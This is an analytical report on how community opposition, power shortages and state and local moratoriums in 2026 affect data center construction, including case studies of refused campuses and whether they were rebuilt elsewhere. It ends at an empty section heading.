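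Sightline attributed the delays to power constraints, community opposition and shortages of grid equipment, according to Hiar (2026), in *Data center construction delays grow*. Its public figures don't show how much of the late capacity is due to each. Olivia Wang, who co-wrote the report, told Latitude Media (2026) that community resistance was "now a true material driver of attrition". But she also said that delays were worst among smaller and newer developers, and a quarter of the 140 projects hadn't disclosed where their power would come from. Sightline's database contained only nine cancellations. That number may understate the losses, since Wang told Hiar that a delay is often the clearest public sign that a project is dead.

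The forecast is hard to reconcile with Sightline's own construction figures. If 30% to 50% of the 16 GW opens late, between 8 and 11 GW opens on time. Only 5 GW was under construction in February, so another 3 to 6 GW would have had to go from no visible work to operation in about ten months. Either the forecast was too optimistic or Sightline had missed some construction. Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that Sightline had missed a lot, and that two of the largest cloud companies alone had more than 5 GW under construction at sites they were building for themselves.

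Historically, about 28% of American data centers due within a year have opened late, according to Goldman Sachs, and Sightline's figure for 2025 was 26%. If 28% is the usual rate, about 4.5 GW of the 16 GW would have been late anyway. Sightline forecasts that 4.8 to 8 GW will be late, which is only 0.3 to 3.5 GW more. Opposition is one of several possible causes of that extra delay. The comparison is rough because Goldman's record covers the United States and Sightline's forecast covers the world.

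The year isn't over, and the evidence so far on Sightline's forecast is mixed. Goldman counted 2.2 GW of new American capacity in the first quarter of 2026 and forecast another 11.5 GW by December, after allowing for delays in developers' schedules. That would bring the year's total to 13.7 GW, compared with 8.5 GW in 2025, but the pace would have to rise to about 3.8 GW a quarter. If Goldman's forecast is even roughly right, 2026 will set a record for new capacity even though many projects will open late. Goldman includes smaller and older projects that Sightline leaves out, so its total can't be used to check Sightline's percentage.

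In July, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) reported the same forecast from a firm called Currence. This is not independent confirmation, because the numbers are Sightline's from February, including the 777 projects and the 5 GW under construction. A new midyear count would almost certainly have found a different amount under construction.

### Why development times haven't fallen

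BloombergNEF measured how long projects took to go from an early stage to a firm commitment, from commitment to construction, and from construction to operation. Latitude Media (2026) reported in January that none of these times had changed. Helen Kou, BloombergNEF's head of U.S. power research, had expected them to fall sharply because technology companies had been buying power developers and building their own generation to avoid delays. When her team asked why the times had not fallen, developers cited local hurdles such as permitting and grid connections, which Kou said had increasingly become the major barrier to getting power quickly.

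Kou's explanation that local obstacles used up the time saved by new methods is plausible, but the measurements would look the same if the new methods hadn't saved much time, or had only made up for the extra work of building larger campuses. The developers' answers also combine local opposition, which can lead a county board to refuse a permit, with slow grid connections, which can take years even in a county where everyone wants the data center.

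The measurements also predate most of the 2026 opposition, and they can miss refusals. If a county stops a project early, the project never completes the step to commitment, so it may be left out of that step's average. Opposition could then stop many projects while the rest moved as fast as before.

In July, BloombergNEF forecast 194 GW of American data center capacity by 2035, 83% more than it had forecast in December, because more projects had entered the pipeline. The forecast assumes that developers will complete projects at historical rates. Mark Daly, who co-wrote it, told Latitude Media that this assumption could be "too generous" given the barriers to construction.

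### How opposition makes other inputs scarcer

Opponents can delay a campus without winning a zoning vote by contesting the power plants and pipelines that would supply it. Project Jupiter, a campus that Stack Infrastructure is developing for Oracle in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, depends on gas for its own power. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, that plan ran into trouble.

The developers applied to run two gas plants, estimating that each would emit just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the threshold for stricter permitting. State reviewers found that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. In March 2026 the state environment department ordered a public hearing and moved its decision from April to July, citing about 7,155 public comments and the applicant's plan to change its filings. Oracle then replaced the turbines with fuel cells, which would emit far less.

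The fuel cells still needed a new gas pipeline. The state land office had refused to let it cross state land, and in April staff at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission objected because the state's historic preservation office hadn't approved the route. Environmental groups joined the case, and in May the commission opened a full review. SemiAnalysis moved its estimate for first power from 2027 to 2029, while Oracle still told investors in June that it would deliver the campus in the first half of 2027.

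Residents didn't cause all of that delay. The emissions estimates and the missing historic approval would have been problems even without protest, and the turbines were in short supply. But organized opposition slowed each step, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. A database that records one cause per project would probably list this one as a power delay.

Transmission lines are also vulnerable to local opposition. A long line can cross several counties that get none of the data center's tax revenue, and building it requires land or access from many owners. If opponents stop a line, they may delay every campus that depends on it, including those in towns that wanted them.

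Opposition can also make investors wary. The investment bank Jefferies told clients that canceled projects were "sapping confidence" among AI investors, according to The Week's *Will the data center backlash halt AI’s advance?*. *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments* (Wilden, 2026) reports that after the November midterm elections, the analytics firm Orennia estimated that 191 GW of planned capacity faced new risk, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia. That figure is capacity at risk, not a forecast of losses, and many of those projects might have failed anyway. But a utility that doubts a data center campus will be built has less reason to build the lines and power plants for it, which could leave other projects short of power too.

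The effect of local opposition on a developer depends on how much money the developer has. Suppose transformers take three years to arrive and a rezoning fight takes one. A rich company can order the transformers before the vote, so the fight delays it little if it wins, and it can use them elsewhere if it loses. A small developer's lender may refuse to fund the deposit until the zoning is secure, in which case the developer orders a year later and opens a year later. This may be part of the reason delays are worse among newer developers, and it suggests that opposition slows the frontier companies' own campuses less than those of the smaller firms that hope to rent space to them.

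Gradient Flow's *The Gap Between the Press Release and the Power Grid* warns that much of the construction boom relies on debt and long leases for projects that haven't started, and that lenders could impose tougher terms if AI revenue disappoints. Those terms would affect developers even in counties that welcome them. So far, though, the evidence points to nervousness about opposition, while spending by the largest companies has kept rising.

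### Whether power shortages hide the effect of opposition

Gradient Flow argues that local opposition has already become "a genuine constraint", and Kou and Wang make similar claims. The opposing view is that power shortages currently limit capacity more than local opposition does, so refusals reduce it only slightly now but would begin to matter if power became easier to get.

The current evidence favors the second view, at least for capacity due by the end of 2027. Goldman Sachs doesn't list opposition among the most common causes of delay. As Knuhtsen and colleagues argue, opposition delays funded projects more often than it stops them. Even Gradient Flow says that in many markets the main difficulty has become getting enough power. Digital IT News' *Bloom Energy 2026 Data Center Power Report Released* (2026) says that Bloom's survey of developers also found power to be the dominant issue,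 with community scrutiny rising. Bloom sells on-site power systems, including the fuel cells for Project Jupiter, so it benefits when developers worry about the grid.

There is less evidence about 2028 and after. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) lists local opposition with labor and equipment shortages as a threat even to projects backed by big technology companies. If TSMC's new factories open on schedule and opposition keeps growing, powered buildings could become scarcer than chips. Even then, local consent would be the binding constraint only if developers had enough electricity and equipment for the sites that communities blocked.

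Several problems often affect the same project. One builder told Utility Dive that a promising site "usually breaks down on power, permitting or labor, and sometimes all three", so asking developers for the main cause won't settle whether local consent is the binding constraint. It would be better to check whether each project refused in 2026 had a firm date for power, equipment on order and a committed tenant. If many had all three, the lack of local consent probably stopped those projects.

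Researchers could also compare contested and uncontested projects of similar size served by the same utility. Both groups would face about the same wait for power, so a consistent difference in opening dates would be a fair estimate of the delay opposition adds. BloombergNEF's national averages can't show this because they mix the two groups.

Chip inventories would show which input is short nationally. If companies have large stocks of AI chips that they can't install for lack of powered halls, buildings are the constraint. If powered halls are empty for lack of chips, refusing a campus does not yet slow compute growth. Chiam and colleagues report rising rental prices even for GPUs almost two generations old, but prices are less useful evidence because a shortage of either chips or buildings would raise them.

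## Whether rejected campuses are built in another county or state

Even if powered buildings become the scarcest input, a refusal costs the country computing power only when nobody builds the same capacity elsewhere in time. Building elsewhere what one place refused is displacement. The share of refused capacity that displacement recovers is the replacement share:

replacement share = extra capacity built elsewhere in time because of refusals ÷ capacity refused

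Capacity at another site counts as a replacement only if the company had not already planned to build it. The replacement share also depends on the deadline used to measure it. Suppose a county refuses a 1 GW campus due in 2028, and the developer responds by opening an 800 MW campus in another county in 2030. The replacement share is zero in 2028 and 80% in 2030. The country has 1 GW less capacity than it would have had for two years, and 0.2 GW less after that.

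### Why developers can move

Training doesn't have to happen near users, so a developer can move a planned training campus a long way. For *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used language models to search company reports, policy documents and news coverage for the reasons behind siting decisions. They found that older data centers were spread out to be near users, while AI data centers cluster in places with plentiful energy, good fiber networks, cool climates and stable policy.

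Ordinary cloud computing is harder to relocate than AI training. The City of Tucson's *Project Blue* (2025), a fact sheet about a campus proposed near the city, described cloud services as the main use of data centers and said they had to be close to population centers. A developer whose cloud campus is rejected may therefore look for another site in the same region instead of searching the whole country, as it could for a training campus.

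Many developers have other sites available before any vote. The Tucson fact sheet mentioned a second site in the city and a third being studied outside it. An option to buy land also lets a developer walk away cheaply if the vote goes badly. In Morgan County, Indiana, a developer later identified as Google secured options on 18 parcels from 10 owners before its first rezoning, according to IBJ's *Morgan County planners recommend approval for proposed data-center campus*.

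Google also looks for sites in several places at once. *The billion-dollar neighbor coming to Morgan County* (Indiana Daily Student, 2026) reports that the manager of the shell company Google used in that county was also linked to projects in Virginia and Arkansas, and to two withdrawn projects in Missouri and Indiana.

Some local governments want data center campuses that others refuse. Leaders in Effingham County, Georgia, say OpenAI's planned $20 billion campus could eliminate the county's property tax on primary homes (Bryan County News, *OpenAI plans $20B data center in Effingham County*, 2026). Brookings, a Washington think tank, argues that secretive site selection makes states and localities compete with each other and fear missing out.

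### What a move costs

A developer who starts again on new land repeats most of the stages before construction. Google's Morgan County campus gives an idea of how long they take:

| Date | Step in Morgan County |
|---|---|
| Early 2024 | Google and the utility AES Indiana approach the county's development agency |
| August 2024 | First landowners sign agreements |
| November 2024 | Engineers start surveying for a water permit |
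| February 2025 | County approves the first rezoning |
| February 2026 | Residents notice earthmoving |
| October 2026 | State regulators approve the power plan |

The land was ready for earthmoving about two years after the first approach. The $737 million power plan took about two and a half years, and Cassel (2026) reported its approval in *Indiana approves AES plan to power Google data center in Monrovia*. Google estimated that the first buildings could take two years to construct. A company starting from nothing after a refusal could easily open four years later, while one with a second site already at the rezoning stage would lose much less time.

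The grid connection is the hardest part of a campus to move. A utility studies whether particular lines and substations can carry a new load, so a different location usually needs a new study and a new place in the queue. A developer who stays in the same utility's territory may be able to reuse some of the earlier work.

Contracts can also tie a company to one place. In May 2026, Fortune reported that the three largest cloud companies had $379 billion in leases that had not yet begun, based on specific sites opening on specific schedules. If a landlord loses its site, the tenant has to find space elsewhere or wait.

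### What happened to five refused projects

The first two projects below went ahead on their original sites after opponents thought they had stopped them. The Buckeye project is the Tract campus that Data Center Watch kept on its list of blocked projects.

| Project | Size | Refused or withdrawn | What followed | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saline Township, Michigan | 250 acres | September 2025 | Construction on the same site | Apparently little |
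| Project Blue, near Tucson, Arizona | 290 acres; first phase 250–350 MW | August 2025 | Construction on the same site, with different cooling | From almost nothing to about two years |
| Franklin Township, Indiana | 468 acres | September 2025 | Google continued with a site in Morgan County | Unknown |
| St. Charles, Missouri | 440 acres | August 2025 | Google announced a site in New Florence in May 2026 | Unknown |
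| Buckeye area, Arizona | $14 billion | Spring 2024 | Tract announced a similar project nearby by August 2024 | A few months before the new announcement; effect on opening unknown |

The Saline Township board refused to rezone farmland for a campus that OpenAI and Oracle would use. The developer sued and the township settled. Fortune reports that construction began weeks after the refusal, well before the official groundbreaking on June 1, 2026 (Michigan Public, *Company leaders optimistic “responsible development” of Saline data center will set example*, 2026).

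In July, the township board unanimously approved a tax break for the project, limited to the original project cost of $4.8 billion (Lee, 2026, *Saline Township board approves Oracle tax abatement*). Obando (2026), in *Walbridge breaks ground on $16B Stargate data center*, had put the cost at $16 billion a month earlier, and Braddock (2026), in *Saline Township to vote on 12-year tax break*, put it at more than $43 billion. A tracker could have recorded any of these amounts as blocked, even though the campus went ahead.

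Project Blue's site is on county land outside Tucson, and the developer, Beale Infrastructure, wanted the city to annex it so that the campus could use city water. In June 2025, a Beale vice president told county supervisors that the company wouldn't buy the land without annexation. On August 6, the city council voted unanimously to end the negotiations, according to Murphy.

Beale went ahead with the rejected campus anyway. AZ Luminaria (2026) reports that it switched to a closed-loop air cooling system that needs little water and arranged for electricity from Tucson Electric Power. One opponent pointed out that the city could withhold water because it owns the water utility, but the electric utility is private. Beale also waived the annexation condition in its land contract, and by April 2026 construction vehicles were clearing the desert.

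It's hard to say how much the refusal delayed the project. Before the vote, Tucson's fact sheet said the first phase could be operating as soon as 2027. In December 2026, Beale said it could be complete by the end of 2028, according to Kunichoff (2026), in *Project Blue aims for 2028 finish as data center proposals multiply*. The gap of one to two years between those dates may overstate the delay, because a phase can start operating before it is complete and the original plan already had construction running into 2028. Four months after the refusal, Beale was still giving 2027 as the project's opening date, according to Axios' *Controversial Project Blue data center nears final OK from Pima County* (2025), so some of any later slip probably had other causes.

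The refusal did change the campus's design. The original first phase would have used about 440 acre-feet of reclaimed water a year, while the wells now on the site have permits for 96 acre-feet of groundwater. Air cooling usually uses more electricity than evaporative cooling, so the redesigned campus may run somewhat fewer chips on the same power connection.

Beale has since proposed a 600-acre campus in nearby Marana, according to AZBEX. This does not appear to be a replacement for Project Blue, because Beale was already considering a third site, possibly in Marana, at the time of the Tucson vote, and it is still building on the original land.

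Google withdrew its proposal for a campus in Franklin Township, Indianapolis, on September 22, 2025, because most of the council opposed it (Mirror Indy, 2025). A week later, the lawyer who had represented Google in Indianapolis spoke at a hearing in Morgan County, where a then unnamed company wanted to enlarge its data center site. WIBC's *Rezoning Proposal Passes Morgan County Plan Commission* reported the connection. The company was Google, and in October the county approved another 158 acres.

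Most of Google's Morgan County campus can't be displacement from Franklin Township, because Google had been working on the Morgan County site since early 2024 and had won its first rezoning there, for 391 acres, seven months before it withdrew from Franklin Township. The 158-acre expansion could be a partial replacement, equal to about a third of the land Google gave up. But the hearing on it came only a week after the withdrawal, so Google had probably applied for the expansion before then. It may have planned the expansion because it expected to lose in Indianapolis, or it may have wanted both sites.

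Google's *Indiana* page also lists a Michigan City site in development, which Google announced in 2026. That date fits a replacement for Franklin Township better, but nothing on the page connects the two.

In August 2025, the developer CRG Cumulus withdrew its application for a data center in St. Charles, Missouri (KBIA, *Public opposition sinks St. Charles data center plans*, 2025). The next month, KCUR reported a link between Google and the project (*Google linked to secretive Missouri data center that spurred protests*, 2025). In May 2026, Google announced a $15 billion investment in Missouri that included a new data center in New Florence, a small community farther west (Google, 2026).

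Google's New Florence campus is a plausible replacement for the withdrawn St. Charles campus, since it is in the same state and was announced nine months after the withdrawal. But Google could equally have developed New Florence anyway. The nine months don't measure the delay, because Google probably started work on New Florence well before announcing it. Measuring the delay would require the opening date Google had planned for St. Charles and the actual opening date of whatever replaced it.

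### Whether competition between jurisdictions will rescue the buildout

The United States has thousands of local governments, and a developer needs only one suitable site for each campus. If one county refuses, another can accept the campus and collect the tax revenue. Ginn argues on these grounds in *Build Energy Abundance or Lose the Future* that restrictive states redirect growth without stopping it. Reason reported that President Trump made a similar appeal in August 2026, saying that communities that reject data centers would "end up being backwards and poor".

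Michigan provides some evidence that a campus rejected in one community could be built in another. Data Center Frontier's *AI Infrastructure's Next Bottleneck May Be Public Acceptance* cites reports of at least 25 Michigan communities with moratoriums in early 2026. Yet in October, Van Buren Township's planning commission voted 5–1 for the final plan for a 1 GW Google campus near Detroit's airport. *Township vote paves way for Michigan's second hyperscale data center* (House, 2026) reports that Google had a 20-year power contract and expected to start drawing electricity by late 2027. Even in Indianapolis, shortly before the Franklin Township proposal was withdrawn, two council members said they would consider data centers in their own districts.

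The big companies' spending also suggests that they expect to find sites. Fortune describes a blocked permit as "a routing problem" from their point of view. In May 2026, after a record quarter for cancellations, the credit-rating agency Moody's raised its forecast for six large companies' capital spending to $785 billion in 2026 and nearly $1 trillion in 2027. The forecast is limited evidence, because much of that money buys chips and memory, so spending can rise with chip prices even if fewer buildings open.

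The main objection is that sites with power are scarce, even though land is plentiful. Chen and colleagues project that fewer than ten regions will account for nearly two-thirds of six large technology companies' data center electricity demand in 2030. In their middle scenario, the companies' demand exceeds 15 terawatt-hours a year (an average draw of about 1.7 GW) in each of Oregon, Virginia, Iowa, Texas and Ireland.

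The study also compares each region's data center demand with its total generating capacity. It suggests that a region may need new transmission lines or extra supply at peak times once this ratio reaches 0.25. The ratio stays below 0.10 in Texas but exceeds 0.25 in Oregon, so a campus refused in Oregon could move to Texas more easily than the reverse. These figures are projections that assume growth rates of 15%, 25% and 35%. The six companies studied include Oracle but not OpenAI, Anthropic or SpaceXAI, so the study is better evidence for the general pattern than for where a particular frontier campus could go.

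Individual developers also move to where power is available. In Oldham County, Kentucky, a company moved its proposed data center to land next to a substation and a power plant (Louisville Public Media, 2025). Google's New Florence site is beside a $35 billion Amazon project that already had approval (KTLO, *Google announces $15 billion data center project in Missouri*, 2026). When displaced projects move to the same few places, they compete for the same power lines, equipment and electricians.

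A company can replace a rejected campus without restoring the capacity the country lost. Suppose ten sites could each have 1 GW of power by 2028.

| Sites developers want by 2028 | Sites open without refusals | Sites open if two counties refuse | National loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 8 | None |
| 9 | 9 | 8 | 1 GW |
| 12 | 10 | 8 | 2 GW |

In the last row, a rich company that loses its site might outbid a smaller developer for one of the other eight sites. Anyone tracing that company would see a successful move, but the smaller developer would have nowhere to build, and the country would still lose the full 2 GW. The companies most able to outbid others include those that supply the leading AI developers, so these suppliers' replacement share could be much higher than the national one.

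Developers may need more than a county board's approval. In April 2026, the water and sewer authority serving Ypsilanti, Michigan, stopped offering new connections to data centers for a year. Data Center Frontier calls this a veto that developers can't easily get around, though a redesign can sometimes remove the need for city water, as it did for Project Blue. State governments may not help developers much either. Reason observes that states often override local limits on housing but are now joining local governments in restricting data centers. Competition between places to host data centers helps developers less as more places refuse at once.

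The competition argument is convincing over several years, especially for companies that can pay for spare sites and wait. It is weaker for any single year, because the number of sites that can get power by a given date is nearly fixed. Developers will most likely replace much of the serious capacity that communities refuse eventually, but some of it will arrive too late to serve the original demand.

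### Why these cases can't give a national rate

Data Center Watch, Heatmap Pro and Carbon Direct don't publish the share of rejected campuses that are built in another county or state. Chen and colleagues study what attracts data centers to a region, but they don't follow projects after a rejection.

Shifts in construction between states wouldn't show whether rejected campuses are built elsewhere. If building slowed in Virginia and sped up in Texas, opposition in Virginia might explain some of the change, but developers already preferred Texas, so construction there would probably have grown anyway.

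The share of the five traced projects that were replaced depends heavily on how replacement is defined. All five have some kind of successor, so a broad definition would put the share at 100%. A strict definition would count only finished campuses on different land that the company wouldn't otherwise have built, and none of the five is known to have led to one. The capacity of Saline Township and Project Blue may survive without moving elsewhere, so a study would have to count recovery on the same site separately.

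Even with an agreed definition, five projects are too few to estimate a national replacement rate. If four out of five randomly chosen projects had been replaced, the 95% confidence interval for that rate would run from about 28% to 99%. That calculation also weights every project equally, though a single gigawatt campus matters more than several small ones.

These five are also not a random sample. Reporters are more likely to follow up on a famous fight, a large company or a project that comes back. A small developer that loses its deposit and gives up may never make the news again, so replacement looks more common than it is. Secrecy has the opposite effect, because a company using shell companies and nondisclosure agreements can move a project without anyone connecting the two sites.

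Most of the refusals are also too recent to show whether the campuses will be built elsewhere. If a campus refused in 2026 is being replaced, the developer may so far have only an option to buy farmland for the new site.

A better study would identify the company that meant to use each project refused in a given year, then compare its plans before the refusal with what it later opened. It would also have to check whether the company had pushed another developer out of a powered site. Utilities are best placed to help because they see connection requests long before the public does and may recognize when one customer has asked about several places.

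## What happens when restrictions spread across many places at once

Backup sites protect a developer only if a single decision can't block them all. Suppose a developer needs one campus and has five candidate sites, each with a 60% chance of approval. If five county boards decide independently, all five refuse about 1% of the time (0.4 to the fifth power). If one statewide rule decides for every site, the developer loses them all 40% of the time, even though the average number of approved sites is three in both cases.

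Most real situations lie between these extremes. A state might have a 20% chance of freezing all approvals, and without a freeze, each site might have a 75% chance of winning approval from its own board. Each site's overall chance is still 60% (0.8 × 0.75), but the chance that all five fail is now about 20%, almost entirely because of the possible freeze.

| How the five decisions are made | Chance that all five fail |
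|---|---|
| Five independent local decisions | 1% |
| Sites split between two states, with one independent rule in each | 16% |
| Possible statewide freeze, otherwise independent local decisions | 20% |
| One statewide rule | 40% |

A sixth site in the same state would barely help against the possible freeze. A site in another state would help much more, unless that state imposed a freeze at the same time. A national moratorium, which some members of Congress have proposed, would subject every American site to a single decision.

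Linked refusals also lower the replacement share for the whole country. In the earlier example of ten 1 GW sites, developers wanted only eight, so two scattered refusals did not reduce the capacity built. A statewide rule that removed four of the ten would leave six, and the country would lose 2 GW.

### How local decisions become linked

Local governments copy each other. *Data Center Moratorium 2026 Tracker* (Adhikari, 2026) uses records of public meetings across the country, which the monitoring company GatherGov classified with a language model. Between January and early September, moratoriums came up in 1,030 places, and in 88 of them the record refers directly to another place's moratorium. El Monte, California, cited neighboring Montebello's moratorium as a template while considering its own. In Gilchrist County, Florida, commissioners pointed to a nearby county's permanent ban and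 asked their attorney to explore something similar.

The 88 are fewer than a tenth of the total, so copying may not explain most of the spread. Councils may instead be reacting to the same news and the same rise in electricity bills. Either way, several of a developer's sites can close at once. Florida went from almost no discussion of moratoriums to 37 places with a formal process within months, many of them in adjacent counties. Such clusters are worse for ordinary cloud campuses than for training campuses, which can be built farther away.

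State legislatures have also become less eager to attract data centers. Bernard (2026), in *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, tracked bills for an environmental justice group and found that about 54 of 473 recent bills (11%) would create or increase incentives, compared with over 32% of an earlier set of 308. Most bills never become law, so these figures are better evidence of legislators' attitudes than of policy. But fewer states now seem to want to compete for the campuses that others refuse, and displacement depends partly on that competition.

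### New York's pause and Maine's veto

New York was the first state to impose a moratorium. On July 14, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order No. 62, which directs the state's environmental agency to stop processing certain permits for new or expanded data centers that can use 50 MW or more. According to *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the order covers only discretionary approvals, where officials exercise judgment. These can include air, water, wetlands and stormwater permits.

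A large project can therefore go ahead if it needs only local zoning and building permits. The order also exempts projects whose state applications were complete before it took effect, and facilities used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or research. According to MeriTalk SLG's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year*, these facilities include the university consortium Empire AI.

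According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the governor's suspension of permits lasts until the state's Department of Public Service completes an environmental study, for which the order sets no deadline. News reports usually call it a one-year pause. The department does have a deadline of February 12, 2027, to publish proposals for connecting large electricity users. The firm also considers it unsettled whether the governor had the authority to suspend permits this way, so a developer could challenge the order in court.

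On June 4 the legislature passed a stricter bill, a one-year moratorium on data centers of 20 MW or more. Its sponsors had originally asked for three years. Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026) describes the bill as a pause on state permits, while the Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud* (2026) says it would also stop construction and the start of operations. If the institute is right, the bill could delay projects that already have their permits. Bloomberg Government's *New York Lawmakers on Track to Halt Data Center Construction* reported that Hochul had until December to approve it, and Dalban's *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far Enough* (2026) reported that it had not yet reached her desk on December 2.

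Estimates of how much capacity the order affects vary widely. DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) reports that data centers had requested nearly 12 GW from the state's grid operator by May 2026, including more than 8 GW in 2025. Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) implies much less, about 0.8 GW at the $12 billion per GW used earlier.

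The Rockefeller Institute describes five proposed projects that are large enough for the order to cover:

| Location | Planned power | Situation in early June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Massena | 635 MW | Before the local planning board |
| Lysander | 300 MW | Stopped by a six-month town moratorium |
| Tonawanda | 300 MW | On hold because of a backlog at the grid operator |
| Ilion | 200 MW | Revised application to a state cleanup program |
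| Albany | 180 MW | No permit applications to the city yet |

The five projects total about 1.6 GW. If all of them would otherwise have opened and the order delayed each by a year, the loss would be about 1.6 gigawatt-years. The real loss is probably much smaller. The Tonawanda project was already waiting for the grid, and the Albany project's developer says it would serve local customers. The institute doesn't name a frontier AI company as the user of any of the five.

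Maine was nearly the first state to act. In April its legislature passed LD 307, which would have stopped data centers above 20 MW until November 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it on April 24. According to the Rockefeller Institute, Mills supported a temporary moratorium and would have signed the bill if it had exempted a project under development at a former paper mill in Jay. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that Governor-elect Hannah Pingree has since called for a pause on construction.

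Long and Webb (2026) report in *‘I wouldn't call it panic’* that by July, lawmakers in 15 states had introduced moratorium bills, but only Maine's and New York's had reached a governor. Virginia's bill would cover data centers of 1 MW or more, while those in Oklahoma, Minnesota and Vermont start at 100 MW. Most of the bills would affect only new construction, but Wisconsin's would stop existing data centers of 100 MW or more from operating until they met certain conditions.

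New York's share of frontier compute is small, so the order matters mainly as an example. One lobbyist told Long and Webb that the industry's real worry "isn't New York specifically, it is the precedent". Axios' *New York offers Democrats a roadmap for data center fight* (2026) likewise describes acting by order while negotiating a law, as Hochul has done, as a possible playbook for other governors. An order can take effect the day a governor signs it, which leaves developers little time to finish their applications.

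### Counts of local moratoriums

Published counts of local restrictions range from 54 to more than 530. A July report from the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, identified 54 local moratoriums, according to S&P Global. Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026) reports that the National League of Cities found 76 local governments that had at least attempted a moratorium or ban, and says the real number is probably higher.

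Georgetown Climate Center's *What to Make of Data Center Moratoriums?* cites Heatmap's August count of more than 530 local laws that ban or restrict data centers. *Data-centre bans top 500 as New York and Texas join in* (Stan, 2026) gave a similar figure that month. The slightly lower October figure in Scripps News' *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026) doesn't indicate a decline, because Scripps counted only moratoriums and bans, while Heatmap also counted laws that merely restrict construction.

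Adhikari's figures separate discussion from action. The tracker's headline count of 632 places that "hit pause" includes places where a council had only introduced an ordinance or asked staff to study one. In 2026, 270 places had adopted a moratorium and another 25 had extended one. Even this combined total of 295 is far above the lowest counts. GatherGov sells its monitoring to developers, who are more likely to pay for it if moratoriums seem widespread.

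Other inventories include measures that do not restrict data centers. Bommarito (2026), in *Moratorium Nation*, lists 222 local moratoriums as of April, but some concern solar farms, wind farms, batteries or cryptocurrency mining, and only 148 of the 222 were in force. Ortiz (2026), in *California cities pull the plug on data centers*, reports at least 26 measures in California since June, including proposals and nonbinding resolutions.

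The inventories agree more closely on how long moratoriums last. Adhikari finds that most last 6 to 18 months and that 12 months is the most common first term. Interconnected (2026), an investor's newsletter, listed 37 active moratoriums at the end of March, mostly one-year pauses, and only three permanent bans. Some moratoriums are much longer or shorter. Huron County, Michigan, approved one for three years, according to News From The States, while Commerce, California, adopted a 45-day emergency pause, which state law lets cities extend to about two years.

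The kinds of restriction differ most in how they treat projects that have already started:

| Measure | What it stops | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Local moratorium | New applications in one city or county, and often pending ones | Approved projects; land across the boundary |
| Permanent local ban | All future data centers in one place | Usually, projects with a legal right to finish; land across the boundary |
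| New York's order | Certain state environmental permits from 50 MW up | Local permits, complete applications and exempt facilities |
| Arizona's freeze on tax breaks | New sales tax breaks for three years | Construction itself |

A pending application is much more vulnerable to a moratorium than an approved one. In Clay County, Florida, the planning commission confirmed that it couldn't approve pending applications while the county's moratorium lasted. A developer whose land option expires during the pause may lose the site even if the county later welcomes data centers.

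By September, five places had repealed their moratoriums and three had let them expire. Social Circle, Georgia, ended its pause once it had written rules for data centers. Olive Branch, Mississippi, overturned its moratorium almost immediately after a developer sued.

### The November ballot measures

In the November 2026 elections, voters decided nearly 40 local measures on data centers, and the industry won only one, in Harwood, North Dakota. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, counts measures in ten states and reports that 77% of voters across them opposed data centers. More than half of the measures began as citizen initiatives. Ruddock reports votes in thirteen states, so the two probably defined a data center measure differently.

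Ten Ohio cities and villages voted on charter amendments to restrict large data centers, with help from the campaign group Conserve Ohio. All ten passed, several with more than 70% of the vote. A charter amendment is more durable than a council's moratorium because a later council can't repeal it with an ordinary vote. In June, more than 88% of voters in Monterey Park, California, had already approved a permanent ban that only another public vote can undo.

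The results are strong evidence of what voters want in places where data centers have become an issue. They don't show how a typical American county would vote, since citizens rarely gather signatures unless many of their neighbors already agree. They also don't translate directly into lost compute, because while some measures rejected a particular project, others banned data centers before anyone had proposed one, which removed a possible site without stopping a campus. Mahoney's ten states include Ohio and Wisconsin, which both have large AI campuses, but not Texas, Georgia or Virginia.

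### How much frontier compute is in the places that acted

None of these counts measures megawatts, so any estimate has to be indirect. Existing frontier compute is almost entirely safe from these restrictions. The three largest sites operating in late November are in Tennessee, Indiana and Texas, and New York was the only state with a moratorium as of September. A local ban beside one of those sites would normally leave it running, as Lordstown's ban did for the Stargate site there. The main exception is Wisconsin's bill, which had only been introduced as of June. Microsoft's Fairwater campus is in Wisconsin and far exceeds the bill's 100 MW threshold.

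New York's 12 GW of requests is about 2% of the 600 GW of proposed American data centers that Wood Mackenzie says are still seeking power. Both figures include many projects that will never open. The capacity affected by local restrictions is harder to total, but many of them cover a single town, and some of those towns, such as Escondido, California, had no applications. A fair guess is that the places that have restricted data centers hold a few percent of the frontier capacity planned for 2028 and after, and almost none of what is due sooner. The guess could be too low, since developers often hide which company will use a site.

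A common reply to claims of a national shutdown is that most restrictions are short, local and in places with few large projects. The 295 places that adopted or extended a moratorium are only about 3% of the more than 9,000 cities and counties that GatherGov tracks. In *Coming to a county near you*, Aton (2026) finds that most local moratoriums are meant to give officials time to write standards. A one-year pause may not delay a campus at all if it was already waiting for a substation.

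The reply is right about the restrictions so far but weaker as a forecast. Suitable sites are much rarer than counties, so 3% of places could contain far more than 3% of the land with power nearby. *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans* (Chang, 2026) reports that restrictions since 2023 are concentrated in the Midwest and South, two of the regions that developers favor. Adhikari finds that places with a live project tend to seek permanent bans, while places acting in advance usually adopt a pause. The strictest measures may therefore apply where developers want to build.

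### Whether Texas and other favored states are still open

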